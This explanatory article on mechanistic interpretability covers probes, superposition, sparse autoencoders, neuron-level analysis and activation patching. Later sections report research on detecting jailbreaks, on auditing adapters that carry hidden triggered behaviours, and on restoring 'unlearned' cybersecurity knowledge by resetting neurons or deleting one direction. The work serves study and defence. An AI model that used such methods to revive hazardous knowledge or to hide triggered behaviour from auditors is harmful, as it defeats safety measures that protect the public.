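# Can deep neural networks be understood from the inside, and does that understanding help to train and steer them?

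## What does it mean to understand a neural network from the inside?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. A training procedure sets the weights through many small corrections, and the people who run it usually cannot explain how the finished network works. Interpretability is the field that tries to find out. Its mechanistic branch studies the computations inside the network by measuring and altering them.

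*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces this work back to the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that networks learn to spread the representation of a concept over many units. In 2014 Zeiler and Fergus visualised what an image classifier had learned, and found that its early layers detected edges and its deeper layers more complex patterns. Most current research concerns the transformer, the type of network behind ChatGPT, Claude and similar assistants.

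### From text to a prediction

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. After "The keys to the cabinet", a good model gives "are" a higher probability than "is", because the verb has to agree with "keys", not the nearer noun "cabinet". Researchers have tested language models on such sentences for about a decade, because the rule is simple to state but a model cannot follow it from the last word alone.

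The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. That vector is the start of the residual stream at the token's position, the running vector that every layer reads and adds to. In pythia-1b, an open research model with about a billion weights, the vector has 2,048 entries and passes through 16 layers. Leaving out a rescaling step, a standard layer makes two additions to it:

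h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The final vector is therefore the starting vector plus everything the layers have added, so a researcher can ask what each part contributed.

Attention heads move information between positions. Each head computes a query, a key and a value at every position from the residual stream. It scores a pair of positions by taking the dot product of one position's query with the other's key and dividing by a constant. The softmax function turns these scores into proportions that sum to one. The head then mixes the values in those proportions and adds the result to the stream. This lets a head bring information from the word "keys" to the position of "cabinet".

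The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately, computing W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the entries in h, adds a bias, and applies a nonlinear function σ, which in the original transformer set negative values to zero. It then multiplies a fixed vector by the result and adds the scaled vector to the stream. Pythia-1b has 8,192 neurons in each layer.

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The weights are the same for every text. The numbers the network computes for a particular text are called its activations.

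### How training sets the weights

Training needs a loss, a number that is high when the output is bad. Gradient descent calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats.

Pretraining starts from random weights, and the loss is low when the model gives high probability to the actual next token in a huge body of text. Fine-tuning continues the process on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, a person or a program scores them, and the updates make high-scoring outputs more probable.

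Developers design a neural network's training process, but no one specifies the mechanisms that come out of it. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), developers almost never understand those mechanisms.

### Why a system with no hidden numbers is still a black box

Anyone with a copy of pythia-1b can print all its weights and record every activation. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares this to having a perfect map of a brain, with an electrode on each neuron. A researcher with all this data still does not know what the model will do with the next prompt.

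*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) explains the puzzle with a distinction from the vision scientist David Marr. We can describe an information-processing machine by its goal, its algorithm, or its physical implementation. For a neural network, we know essentially everything about the implementation, which is matrix multiplication, but we don't know the algorithm.

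We also cannot simply read the algorithm from the weights, because very different weights can perform the same task. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, trained three tiny transformers on the same four-symbol prediction task from different random starting points. All three came close to the best possible accuracy, but their weights had almost nothing in common. Much of what we see in a single network may therefore be due to chance in its training run.

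### Reading what is there

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals, such as controlling it. In practice, results in the field fall into four grades: reading what information is present in the network, predicting its behaviour on new inputs, changing its behaviour as intended, and stating the algorithm it uses. Success at one does not guarantee success at the others, as the agreement example makes fairly clear.

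The standard tool for reading is the linear probe, which *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) traces to work by Alain and Bengio. A researcher collects activations h for many nouns, labels each noun singular or plural, and fits

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

where p is the estimated probability that the noun is plural and the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The vector w and the number b belong to the probe; the model itself does not change. One can think of w as a direction, with w·h measuring how far an activation lies along it. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, fitted such probes to BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, and could recover the number of nouns and verbs almost perfectly at every layer.

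The probe alone does not show that BERT uses this information to choose verbs. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates why with a toy network that takes three numbers, i, j and k. Its three hidden units compute i + j, i + j + k, and k, and their output weights are 0, 1 and 0. Given 2, 3 and 4, the hidden units hold 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe on the first unit recovers i + j on every input, which might suggest that the network adds the first two numbers and then the third. But the first unit's output weight is 0, so replacing the 5 with 500 leaves the output at 9.

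Overwriting a value to see what happens is an intervention, and it settled in one step what no amount of probing could. In a language model, the corresponding test is to remove the information and watch the behaviour. Lasri and colleagues replaced each activation by

h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

which deletes the part of it that lies along the probe's direction. They then fitted a new probe and repeated the deletion until no linear probe could find grammatical number any more. BERT turned out to depend on what they had removed, though it used separate directions for nouns and for verbs. In this case the information was both present and in use. That is not the general rule: Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, who introduced this kind of test, found that a probe's accuracy on a property did not correlate with the property's importance for the model's task.

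Newer and larger models show the same gap between what a probe can read and what affects the model's answers. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemma-2-9B to answer falsely when asked whether statements were true. They split its activations into thousands of component directions, then ranked these by their weight in an existing truth probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 of the top 100 components appeared on both lists. Deleting components on both lists flipped 13 to 27 per cent of the answers, depending on how many were deleted, compared with about 6 per cent for components that only the probe weighted heavily and 1 per cent for random ones. When the components were chosen using half of the statements and tested on the other half, the difference shrank to 12 per cent for shared components against 8.5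 per cent for probe-only ones, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction. The gap also varies between models. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), directions that encoded a hierarchical relation gave fairly good control over two Llama models but only weak control over Qwen3 14B, where the relation was often just as readable.

### Predicting and changing behaviour

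Somebody who understood how pythia-1b handles agreement should be able to predict which sentences it will get wrong. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, tested the model on pairs of sentences that differ only in the number of the subject. The finished model got both sentences right in 94.8 per cent of pairs. Its errors came where a noun of the opposite number stood between subject and verb, as "cabinet" does in the running example. A linguist could have predicted this without looking inside the model, since people make the same mistake. But the linguist would not have guessed that an early version of the model, less than 2 per cent of the way through training, scored 99 per cent. Yao and colleagues call the decline "somewhat mysterious", even though they know this mechanism about as well as anyone knows any mechanism in a language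 model.

Attempts to change the behaviour have been more successful. In each of six language models from four families, Schiffman found a single axis in a late layer that encodes grammatical number. Reversing an activation's position along that axis makes the model treat a singular subject as plural. For the prompt "The key next to the cabinets", the reversal cut the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. With the reversal applied throughout a longer text, GPT-2 Medium continued the Declaration of Independence with "all men is created equal".

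Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, found a similar direction in Gemma 2B using only English sentences. Adding or subtracting it also switched the verb between singular and plural in Spanish sentences, while the most probable tokens other than verbs stayed mostly the same. An intervention that turned "is" into "are" but garbled the rest of the sentence would not change the model's behaviour "as intended".

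### Stating the algorithm

It is possible to control a model's behaviour without knowing the mechanism behind it. Yao and colleagues also tried to describe the mechanism, in this case for subject-verb agreement in pythia-1b. They reason that any such mechanism has to store whether the subject is singular or plural, carry that information to the position just before the verb, and favour the matching verb form. They looked for parts of the model that do each job and found 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten of the neurons are active at the subject's position and respond strongly to plural nouns. The attention head, in layer 13, carries the signal forward, almost entirely along one dimension. The other eight neurons, in the last layers, affect the choice of verb, though some of them push against the correct form.

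Yao and colleagues tested the claim with two interventions. They measured the average log ratio of the right verb's probability to the wrong verb's, which was 3.48 in the intact model. When they replaced the circuit's activations with average values, it fell to 0.76, a loss of 78 per cent. When they instead copied in the circuit's activations from the same sentence with "key" changed to "keys", or the reverse, it fell to −2.29. Swapping the whole sentence would have given −3.48, so the circuit alone produced 83 per cent of the full change. The circuit also worked on sentences from Wikipedia, with scores of 73 and 82 per cent, but failed when an adverb followed the usual template.

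This result is good but partial. Yao and colleagues say the circuit is not the complete mechanism, since another head and some neurons at the preposition also carry the signal. They picked a few of the neurons by hand, and they had to leave out the first layer's MLP at the subject because the whole computation failed when they disabled it. They suspect that this MLP is where the model first detects that "keys" is plural. The circuit is also specific to the finished model. Early in training, two different heads carried the signal, and the model's accuracy hardly changed when the layer-13 head took over.

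### What counts as an explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer a standard against which to judge such results. An explanation is mechanistic, on their definition, if it has four properties:

- It is model-level: it concerns the network itself, not the larger product with its prompts, tools and sampling rules.
- It is ontic: the things it refers to really exist in the network and are not just convenient fictions.
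- It is causal-mechanistic: it goes step by step from cause to effect without unexplained gaps.
- It is falsifiable: some observation could show it to be wrong.

The agreement circuit does well on most of these conditions, but it fails the causal one because the first layer is missing.

They also separate two senses of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match the model's as well. "Add i and j, then add k" always gives the same output as the toy network above but takes different steps, so it is only behaviourally faithful. Explanatory faithfulness presupposes that the network has something inside for an explanation to match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network that generalises to new data does, because it has picked up regularities in the world and its internal computations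 amount to an implicit explanation of its outputs.

Whether people can understand that explanation is a separate question. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the hopeful answer the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form holds that humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of such a network, given enough time and good tools, while its weak form holds that they can understand most of it. The principle could fail if the network needs concepts that no human could understand, which they call alien concepts. They present the principle as a conjecture the field needs, without arguing that it is true, and leave others to prove or refute it.

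The agreement work does little to settle the question, because linguists had the concept of grammatical number long before anyone looked for it in a network. A better test is a case where the method was unfamiliar. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned to do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using Fourier transforms, a strategy researchers recognised only in retrospect. That is encouraging, but the network was tiny and the mathematics was already in textbooks.

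People who fund and do this research mostly want something more practical than a proof of the conjecture. Sharkey and colleagues list better control of behaviour and improved training among the field's goals. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in a 2025 essay that the work is urgent, and the company Goodfire has called for "intentional design" of what models learn. They hope that knowing a network's mechanisms will make its behaviour easier to guide and its training more efficient. The flipped verbs are some evidence that it helps to guide behaviour, on a very easy task, although Barez and colleagues warn that even a correctly identified mechanism does not automatically give reliable control. The claim about training needs a different kind of evidence. Pythia-1b learned agreement in the first 2 per cent of its training, but the circuit kept changing long afterwards, and a diagram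 of the final circuit does not show how to reach it with less computation.

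## What are the readable units inside a network?

The agreement circuit in pythia-1b was fairly easy to describe because ten of its neurons respond strongly to plural nouns. If every neuron were like that, a researcher could write down what each one in a network does and work out the rest from the connections. Early research on image classifiers took roughly this approach. Sharkey and colleagues link it to the "neuron doctrine" in neuroscience, which treats the single neuron as the basic unit of the nervous system.

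Individual neurons are hard to interpret because many seem to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. In InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In a small language model that Anthropic studied in 2023, one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. When the cat-and-car neuron is active, we don't know whether it is responding to a cat or a car, or which of the two a strong connection to a later neuron is about.

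### Three features in two dimensions

The usual explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions. A feature is a property that the network represents, such as "this text is in Korean". An n-dimensional space can hold only n directions at right angles to each other, but far more that are nearly at right angles. In the 2,048-dimensional residual stream of pythia-1b, the dot product of two random unit vectors typically has a magnitude of about 0.02 (1/√2048), and a dot product of 0 means an exact right angle.

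A tiny example shows what the overlap costs. Suppose a network has two neurons but three features to store, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each of which is 1 when present and 0 when absent. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0)

d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)

d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The stored vector is h = x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + x₃d₃, and the reading for feature i is the dot product dᵢ·h. Any two of the directions have a dot product of −0.5, so each feature that is present interferes with the other two by adding −0.5 to their readings.

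When only feature 1 is present, h = (1, 0) and the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting negative numbers to zero, as the neurons of the original transformer do, leaves 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. When features 1 and 2 are both present, h = (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. Setting the negative number to zero leaves the right two features at half their proper strength. When all three are present, the directions cancel, so h = (0, 0) and the information is lost.

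So the scheme works if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Suppose there are three features, each present on 1 per cent of inputs, independently of the others. Then only about 1 per cent of the inputs that have any feature have more than one. If each feature were present on half of all inputs, the figure would be 57 per cent. Many properties of text are sparse in this sense. For example, most text is not in Korean and does not mention cats.

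The two neurons in the example look as confusing as the real ones. The second is positive for feature 2, negative for feature 3 and zero for feature 1. Each feature has its own direction, but neither neuron represents a single feature. If we rotated all three directions by the same angle, the features would be stored equally well, but each neuron would respond to a different mixture of them. If real networks work like this, we can learn very little from which particular features share a neuron.

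### The sparse autoencoder

On this view researchers should look for directions, and they need a way to find them without knowing the features in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that they train for the purpose on a large collection of activations. Its encoder turns an activation h into a longer list of numbers,

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Its decoder tries to rebuild the activation from that list:

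ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is a direction of length 1, and the matching entry of f, called a latent, gives the amount of that direction in h. Training minimises the average of

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that pushes most latents to zero, and the constant λ sets how much error to accept in exchange for fewer active latents. Some later versions replace the penalty with a rule that keeps only the k largest latents. This training doesn't change the language model. Afterwards a person, or more often another language model, labels each latent based on the texts that activate it most.

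Suppose an SAE has found the three directions in the example and its encoder takes the same dot products as before. When one feature is present, it rebuilds h exactly. When two are present, the latents are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the rebuilt vector is half as long as h, with a squared error of 0.25. The penalty also shrinks the latents. For a single feature of strength 1, the loss (1 − a)² + λa is lowest at a = 1 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.1 the latent is 0.95 instead of 1.

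SAEs produced striking results at first. In 2023 Anthropic used one to split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. *The Story So Far*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recounts that one of these features stood for God. In 2024 Anthropic trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its commercial models. A latent for the Golden Gate Bridge responded to mentions of the bridge in several languages and to photographs of it. OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 the same year, and Google DeepMind published a large set of SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models.

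It is much less clear that the latents are the network's own units. An SAE is trained to rebuild activations from few latents, which is not quite the same as finding those units. In a larger dictionary, a latent for dogs may split into separate latents for different breeds, which is called feature splitting, and no dictionary size is obviously the correct one. The penalty can also make a latent misleading. If a network represents a poodle as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, "dog" and "poodle-like", using a separate latent for each incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single latent pointing midway between them rebuilds the same vector with a value of √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41λ. The SAE therefore does better by using the merged latent for poodles and leaving the "dog" latent at zero, which researchers call feature absorption. Someone who reads only the texts on which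 the "dog" latent is active would not notice that it is inactive for poodles.

### The comparison with plain probes

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check an SAE against. So in 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs help with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in a user's prompt. They used activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Some of the harmful prompts included a jailbreak, text meant to trick the model into complying. Other prompts only looked harmful, such as an instruction to count the words in a dangerous request.

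In the most important test, the team trained its detectors on 4,046 examples and tried them on 3,850 from other datasets, including jailbreaks and harmless disguises absent from the training data. They expected SAEs to do better here. An ordinary linear probe uses every dimension of the activation and might fit accidental patterns in the training set, while a detector that uses only a few meaningful latents should have fewer chances to do so.

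The ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on the new data. A detector that used the single best latent could not fit the training examples. With about 20 latents, the detector fitted them and did well on similar prompts, but was distinctly worse on the new data. Part of the problem was that the SAEs had been trained on ordinary text, which did not include the model's replies in conversations. Further training on chats closed only about half the gap.

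The team also trained an ordinary linear probe on the SAE's reconstructed vectors, and on unfamiliar data it too did significantly worse than a probe trained on the originals. The SAE was apparently discarding information about harmful intent. An SAE can have a small average reconstruction error and still lose the information needed for a particular task.

Other groups had similar experiences. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could match SAEs at spotting false correlations and poor-quality data, two jobs for which SAEs had looked promising. A related post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, warns that reconstruction loss, which developers of new SAEs have mostly tried to improve, may be a poor guide to usefulness. Smith and colleagues gave basic SAE research a lower priority and suggested that the field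 had over-invested in it, but they did not call SAEs useless. They had learned from SAE latents, for instance, that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether a prompt ended in brackets, and they corrected this before running the comparison.

The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that the experiment really tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, not whether the SAE was good. He argued that this could be false even with a perfect SAE, so its detectors might generalise no better than an ordinary probe. One of the DeepMind researchers answered that he would have accepted a slightly worse score, but that a large gap meant the SAE had failed to find the right concepts. Marks's point seems right about the detectors with few latents, but it does not explain why an ordinary probe also did worse on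 the rebuilt activations.

Marks sees the value of such tools in cases where nobody has labelled examples of the thing to be removed. In earlier work, he and others used SAE latents to stop a classifier from relying on gender when it guessed people's professions, without any data labelled by gender. But he concedes that deleting gendered words from the text does well on the same task.

### The case for going back to neurons

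If SAEs give an incomplete and somewhat arbitrary picture, researchers can look for a better dictionary, train new models to be more readable (for instance with most of their weights at zero), or reconsider whether neurons are useful units after all. Several groups took the third approach in 2026. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons were as sparse a set of features as SAE latents, and used them to trace circuits.

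Nick Cammarata, now at Goodfire, made the boldest statement in October, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He co-authored the InceptionV1 research that helped establish the older view, but now thinks he and his colleagues misread their evidence. He calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis.

His figures concern "neuron poles". Many recent language models have gated neurons, whose activation is a product of two terms,

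a = SiLU(w_gate·h) × (w_up·h)

where SiLU is a smoothed version of ReLU. The second factor can be negative, so a neuron can either add its fixed vector to the residual stream or subtract it, and the two signs can have different meanings. Each sign is a pole. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. An OpenAI project that he started in 2023 had found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure.

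Cammarata acknowledges that it is hard to tell how much of this change is in the networks and how much is in the measuring. The share he reports depends on how weak an activation he counts. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and a strict judge could count those as further jobs. The share also depends on whether "strong" means the top few per cent of a neuron's activations or those above some fraction of its maximum, and on what counts as one thing, for instance whether similar idioms in two languages do. The tools are also sometimes wrong. The Titanic neuron seemed to have an unrelated job until he noticed that it was often predicting the word "boat", which his software missed because it analysed only the preceding text. In smaller samples that he checked more closely, counting only strong activations, he estimates that about 97 per cent of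 neurons are not arbitrary mixtures. He included an overall score partly because early readers felt lost without one, but he advises against relying on it.

Cammarata is more interested in why features share a neuron. Superposition predicts that they share it only because they rarely occur together. He instead proposes "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops new features during training from those it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". These features might seem unrelated to someone who examined the neuron only at the end of training.

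Cammarata reinterprets InceptionV1 along the same lines. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been interpretable, which the field took as a sign of superposition. He blames flaws in the architecture, made worse by weak tools. When he retrained the model with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, he found 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. He reports that neurons in the small versions covered broader categories, rather than combining unrelated things as superposition would predict. For example, a small version had one neuron for cars in general where a larger one had several for particular kinds.

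The original evidence for superposition in that model included a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread its signal over a group of dog neurons, as if to store it for later use. Cammarata re-examined the circuit and found that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published example of such a circuit. This seriously weakens the best-known example of superposition, but it is weaker evidence about language models, which have to represent far more things than an image classifier with a thousand categories.

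### How sparse are the neurons?

The main evidence for language models comes from the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). Tigges, Kowal and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. When they set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. If the weak activations matter so little, a description of a neuron can mostly ignore them.

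Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied, and tested whether the descriptions could predict the neurons' activity. Given only a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This test is rather easy, since random text is seldom close to the neuron's subject. In a harder test, they removed a neuron and replaced its activations with ones simulated from its description, token by token. This repaired 73 per cent of the damage that a simulation could have repaired. They do accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

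The sparsity figure has not generalised well. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) kept the allowed rise in loss at 2.9 per cent and measured the share of neurons that each of 23 open models needed per token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, whose models have no experts, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, which is still nearly three times the 7.8 per cent that Tigges and colleagues had kept. The number of neurons needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The 7.8 per cent also excludes the expert that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues had left untouched. With that expert's neurons included, their model had kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons.

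Neurons in mixture-of-experts models may also look more selective than they are. inneratom-ai found that expert neurons look unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sends them. In two such models, sorting the tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from sorting the tokens. Nobody has yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used.

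The 90 per cent estimate could still be right, because it is about what neurons mean, not how many of them a token requires. Each neuron could have a single clear job even if a model needed 286,000 of them per token, but a researcher trying to explain one prediction would then have to go through a very long list of neurons.

### Looking at what a neuron adds

Older studies mostly examined which inputs activate a neuron. Two November 2026 posts from Anthropic's fellowship programme also examine what the neuron adds to the residual stream. In one of them, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) did this with the J-lens, a tool that translates a vector inside the model into the words it makes the model more likely to produce.

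One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pushes the model towards the word "John" on both a question about a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and a question about the author of the fourth Gospel (John). From its inputs alone, the neuron looks clearly polysemantic.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of sampled cases. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the meaning stayed roughly the same across most of them, which counters an older worry that each layer has its own code. Facts, however, are spread over many neurons. 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese press report on the two posts, says that for 15 of 18 facts tested, the researchers had to remove between 44 and 273 neurons to make the model lose the fact. Most of those neurons stood for something related to it. When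 the researchers interfered with the neurons behind the answer that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges, another Latin American writer.

How impressive the 1 per cent is depends on what we want to use the units for. Representing two unrelated concepts "at once" is a narrower condition than having two unrelated roles on different occasions, which is what polysemanticity used to mean. The "John" neuron has one role if we count words, but two if we want to remove a model's knowledge of hacking tools and keep its knowledge of the Bible.

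### Putting neurons to work

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tests whether neurons are useful as tools, as Smith and colleagues had tested SAEs. Shone and Dunlap picked neurons by their descriptions and outputs, without any training or labelled examples. As detectors of harmful text, the neurons generally beat keyword search and similarity search but usually lost to classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAE latents had also lost to probes, but the neurons required no second network. For steering, which means adding a vector to the activations to change behaviour, the neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods.

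According to 凤凰网, the researchers collected 68 adapters, small sets of extra weights that change how a model behaves. Fifty-eight carried a hidden behaviour and ten were clean. One adapter, for example, made the model bring up Israeli food only if the year was 2027, so ordinary questions would never reveal it. The auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, examined each of the 58 three times with each of three sets of tools. It identified the behaviour in 40 per cent of audits when it could see only the model's outputs, 61 per cent when it could also push the model along the main directions in which fine-tuning had changed it, and 75 per cent when it had neuron readings as well.

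The neurons therefore account for the last 14 points, and the other tool for the 21 points before that. Claude Opus 5.5 also graded the answers against descriptions of what each adapter had been trained to do. Still, the neurons revealed things that the other tools had not. Shone and Dunlap think the neurons help because fine-tuning reuses neurons that already had their functions after pretraining.

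They also studied unlearning, which is training meant to delete dangerous knowledge. Developers usually check the result with multiple-choice questions, and a model that scores about 25 per cent on four-option questions seems to have forgotten the subject. They took 23 models that had been through unlearning on cybersecurity, removed the letters A to D, and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the answers. 凤凰网 reports that in 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still had the highest probability on most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

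That comparison needs only the model's output probabilities. Examining the neurons helped to show how the methods had hidden the knowledge. Some methods had in effect installed a trigger, so that text about cybersecurity disrupted the model's later computation. Others let the model reach the answer in its middle layers, then suppressed it near the end by amplifying neurons that are active on all text, typically by a factor of 3 to 50. In a few models, the researchers restored dozens of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state, and some of the suppressed answers ranked first again. For two of the methods, K-FADE and CUT, deleting a single direction from the activations raised the share of questions on which the correct answer ranked first from 32–47 per cent to 72–84 per cent.

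Shone and Dunlap conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. Theirs seems the most convincing use of neurons in the two posts, because they intervened on the mechanism they had proposed and the answers came back. Others have reached similar conclusions without looking inside the models. In 2024 Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained unlearned models on some of the deleted facts, and accuracy on other deleted facts returned to 88 per cent of its original level. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Hughes, 2026) describes a Microsoft experiment in which reworded questions and strategic prompts gave different results from standard tests.

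### What would settle the matter

The two views overlap more than the essays' titles imply. Pythia-1b has 131,072 neurons, and their vectors cannot all be at right angles because they share a residual stream with only 2,048 dimensions. If each neuron has its own job, the residual stream has to hold many overlapping directions, so superposition occurs there instead. Linsefors (2026) defends roughly this combination in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. She argues that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do, and that superposition everywhere would create too much noise. Even if each neuron had its own job, SAEs could still be useful, since researchers often train SAEs on the residual stream, as Smith and colleagues did.

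Researchers still disagree about whether the things that share a neuron belong together. A blind labelling study would help, in which judges fix the thresholds beforehand and apply the same rules to neurons, SAE latents and random directions without knowing which is which. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study of the 90 per cent claim. Repeated training runs would be a sharper test. If neurons grow by generalising, each new job should start close to an old one, which researchers can check on copies of a model saved during training. If superposition is responsible, a neuron's new jobs should be unrelated to its old ones, and which jobs share a neuron should vary arbitrarily between runs.

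A single well-documented circuit could also be strong evidence. Superposition among neurons requires some later part of the network to read a feature from a combination of neurons that are otherwise unrelated to it. Finding several such circuits in a modern language model would cast serious doubt on Cammarata's hypothesis. If a systematic search found none, the older account would be hard to believe.

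To find out whether neurons are useful in practice, the obvious experiment is to run them through DeepMind's test with the unfamiliar jailbreaks. A full set of neurons would have the advantage of no reconstruction error, because an MLP's output is exactly the sum of what its neurons add, plus any constant term. But even a complete catalogue of neurons would leave out attention heads, such as the one that carried the subject's number (singular or plural) to the verb in the agreement circuit.

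## Can a behaviour be traced through the network step by step?

A list of a network's neurons or SAE latents does not show how these parts work together on a particular prompt. To find that out, researchers look for a circuit, a set of connected parts that carry out an identifiable computation. They have traced a few tiny networks almost completely, but in large language models they have traced only some of the steps behind some answers, usually one prompt at a time.

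### Activation patching

The basic technique is activation patching, which Yao and colleagues used on the agreement circuit. It needs two inputs that differ in one respect, such as "The key to the cabinets" and "The keys to the cabinets".

1. Run the model on the first input and record a measure m₁ of its output, such as how strongly it prefers "are" to "is".
2. Run it on the second input, record m₂ in the same way, and save the activations.
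3. Run it on the first input again, but overwrite one activation with the saved value from the second run. Let the rest of the model compute as usual, and record m₃.

The effect of the patched activation is

(m₃ − m₁) / (m₂ − m₁)

An effect of 0 means that copying the activation made no difference, and an effect of 1 means that copying it was enough to turn the first output into the second.

Replacing the starting vector at the position of "key" must give 1, because the inputs differ only there. Replacing the final vector at the last position must also give 1, because the model computes its prediction from that vector alone. Patching the layers in between one by one shows where the information moves from the position of "key" to the last position. In pythia-1b, it moves mostly through the attention head in layer 13.

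The choice of inputs limits what the method can find. Both sentences need a verb, so a part of the model that detects this has the same activation in both runs, and its measured effect is 0 however much the model depends on it.

Patching is also slow, since every patch needs its own run. Patching every neuron in pythia-1b at five positions would take about 655,000 runs. A shortcut called attribution patching approximates the effect of each patch by multiplying the difference between the two saved activations by the rate at which m changes with that activation. One backward calculation gives this rate for every neuron. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) note that automated methods of this kind isolate the important parts of a model but do not explain what those parts do.

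### Addition on a circle

The best example of a full explanation is that of a small transformer that learned modular addition. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it to take two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and output the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. The transformer had one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs.

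Modular addition works like a clock face with 113 marks, where adding a number means turning the hand. The network represents a number a as a point on a circle with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa). Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k sets how many marks the hand moves for each unit. To add b, the network has to turn the point further by the angle wb, and school trigonometry gives the new coordinates:

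cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The attention and MLP layers compute these. The final matrices then give every possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

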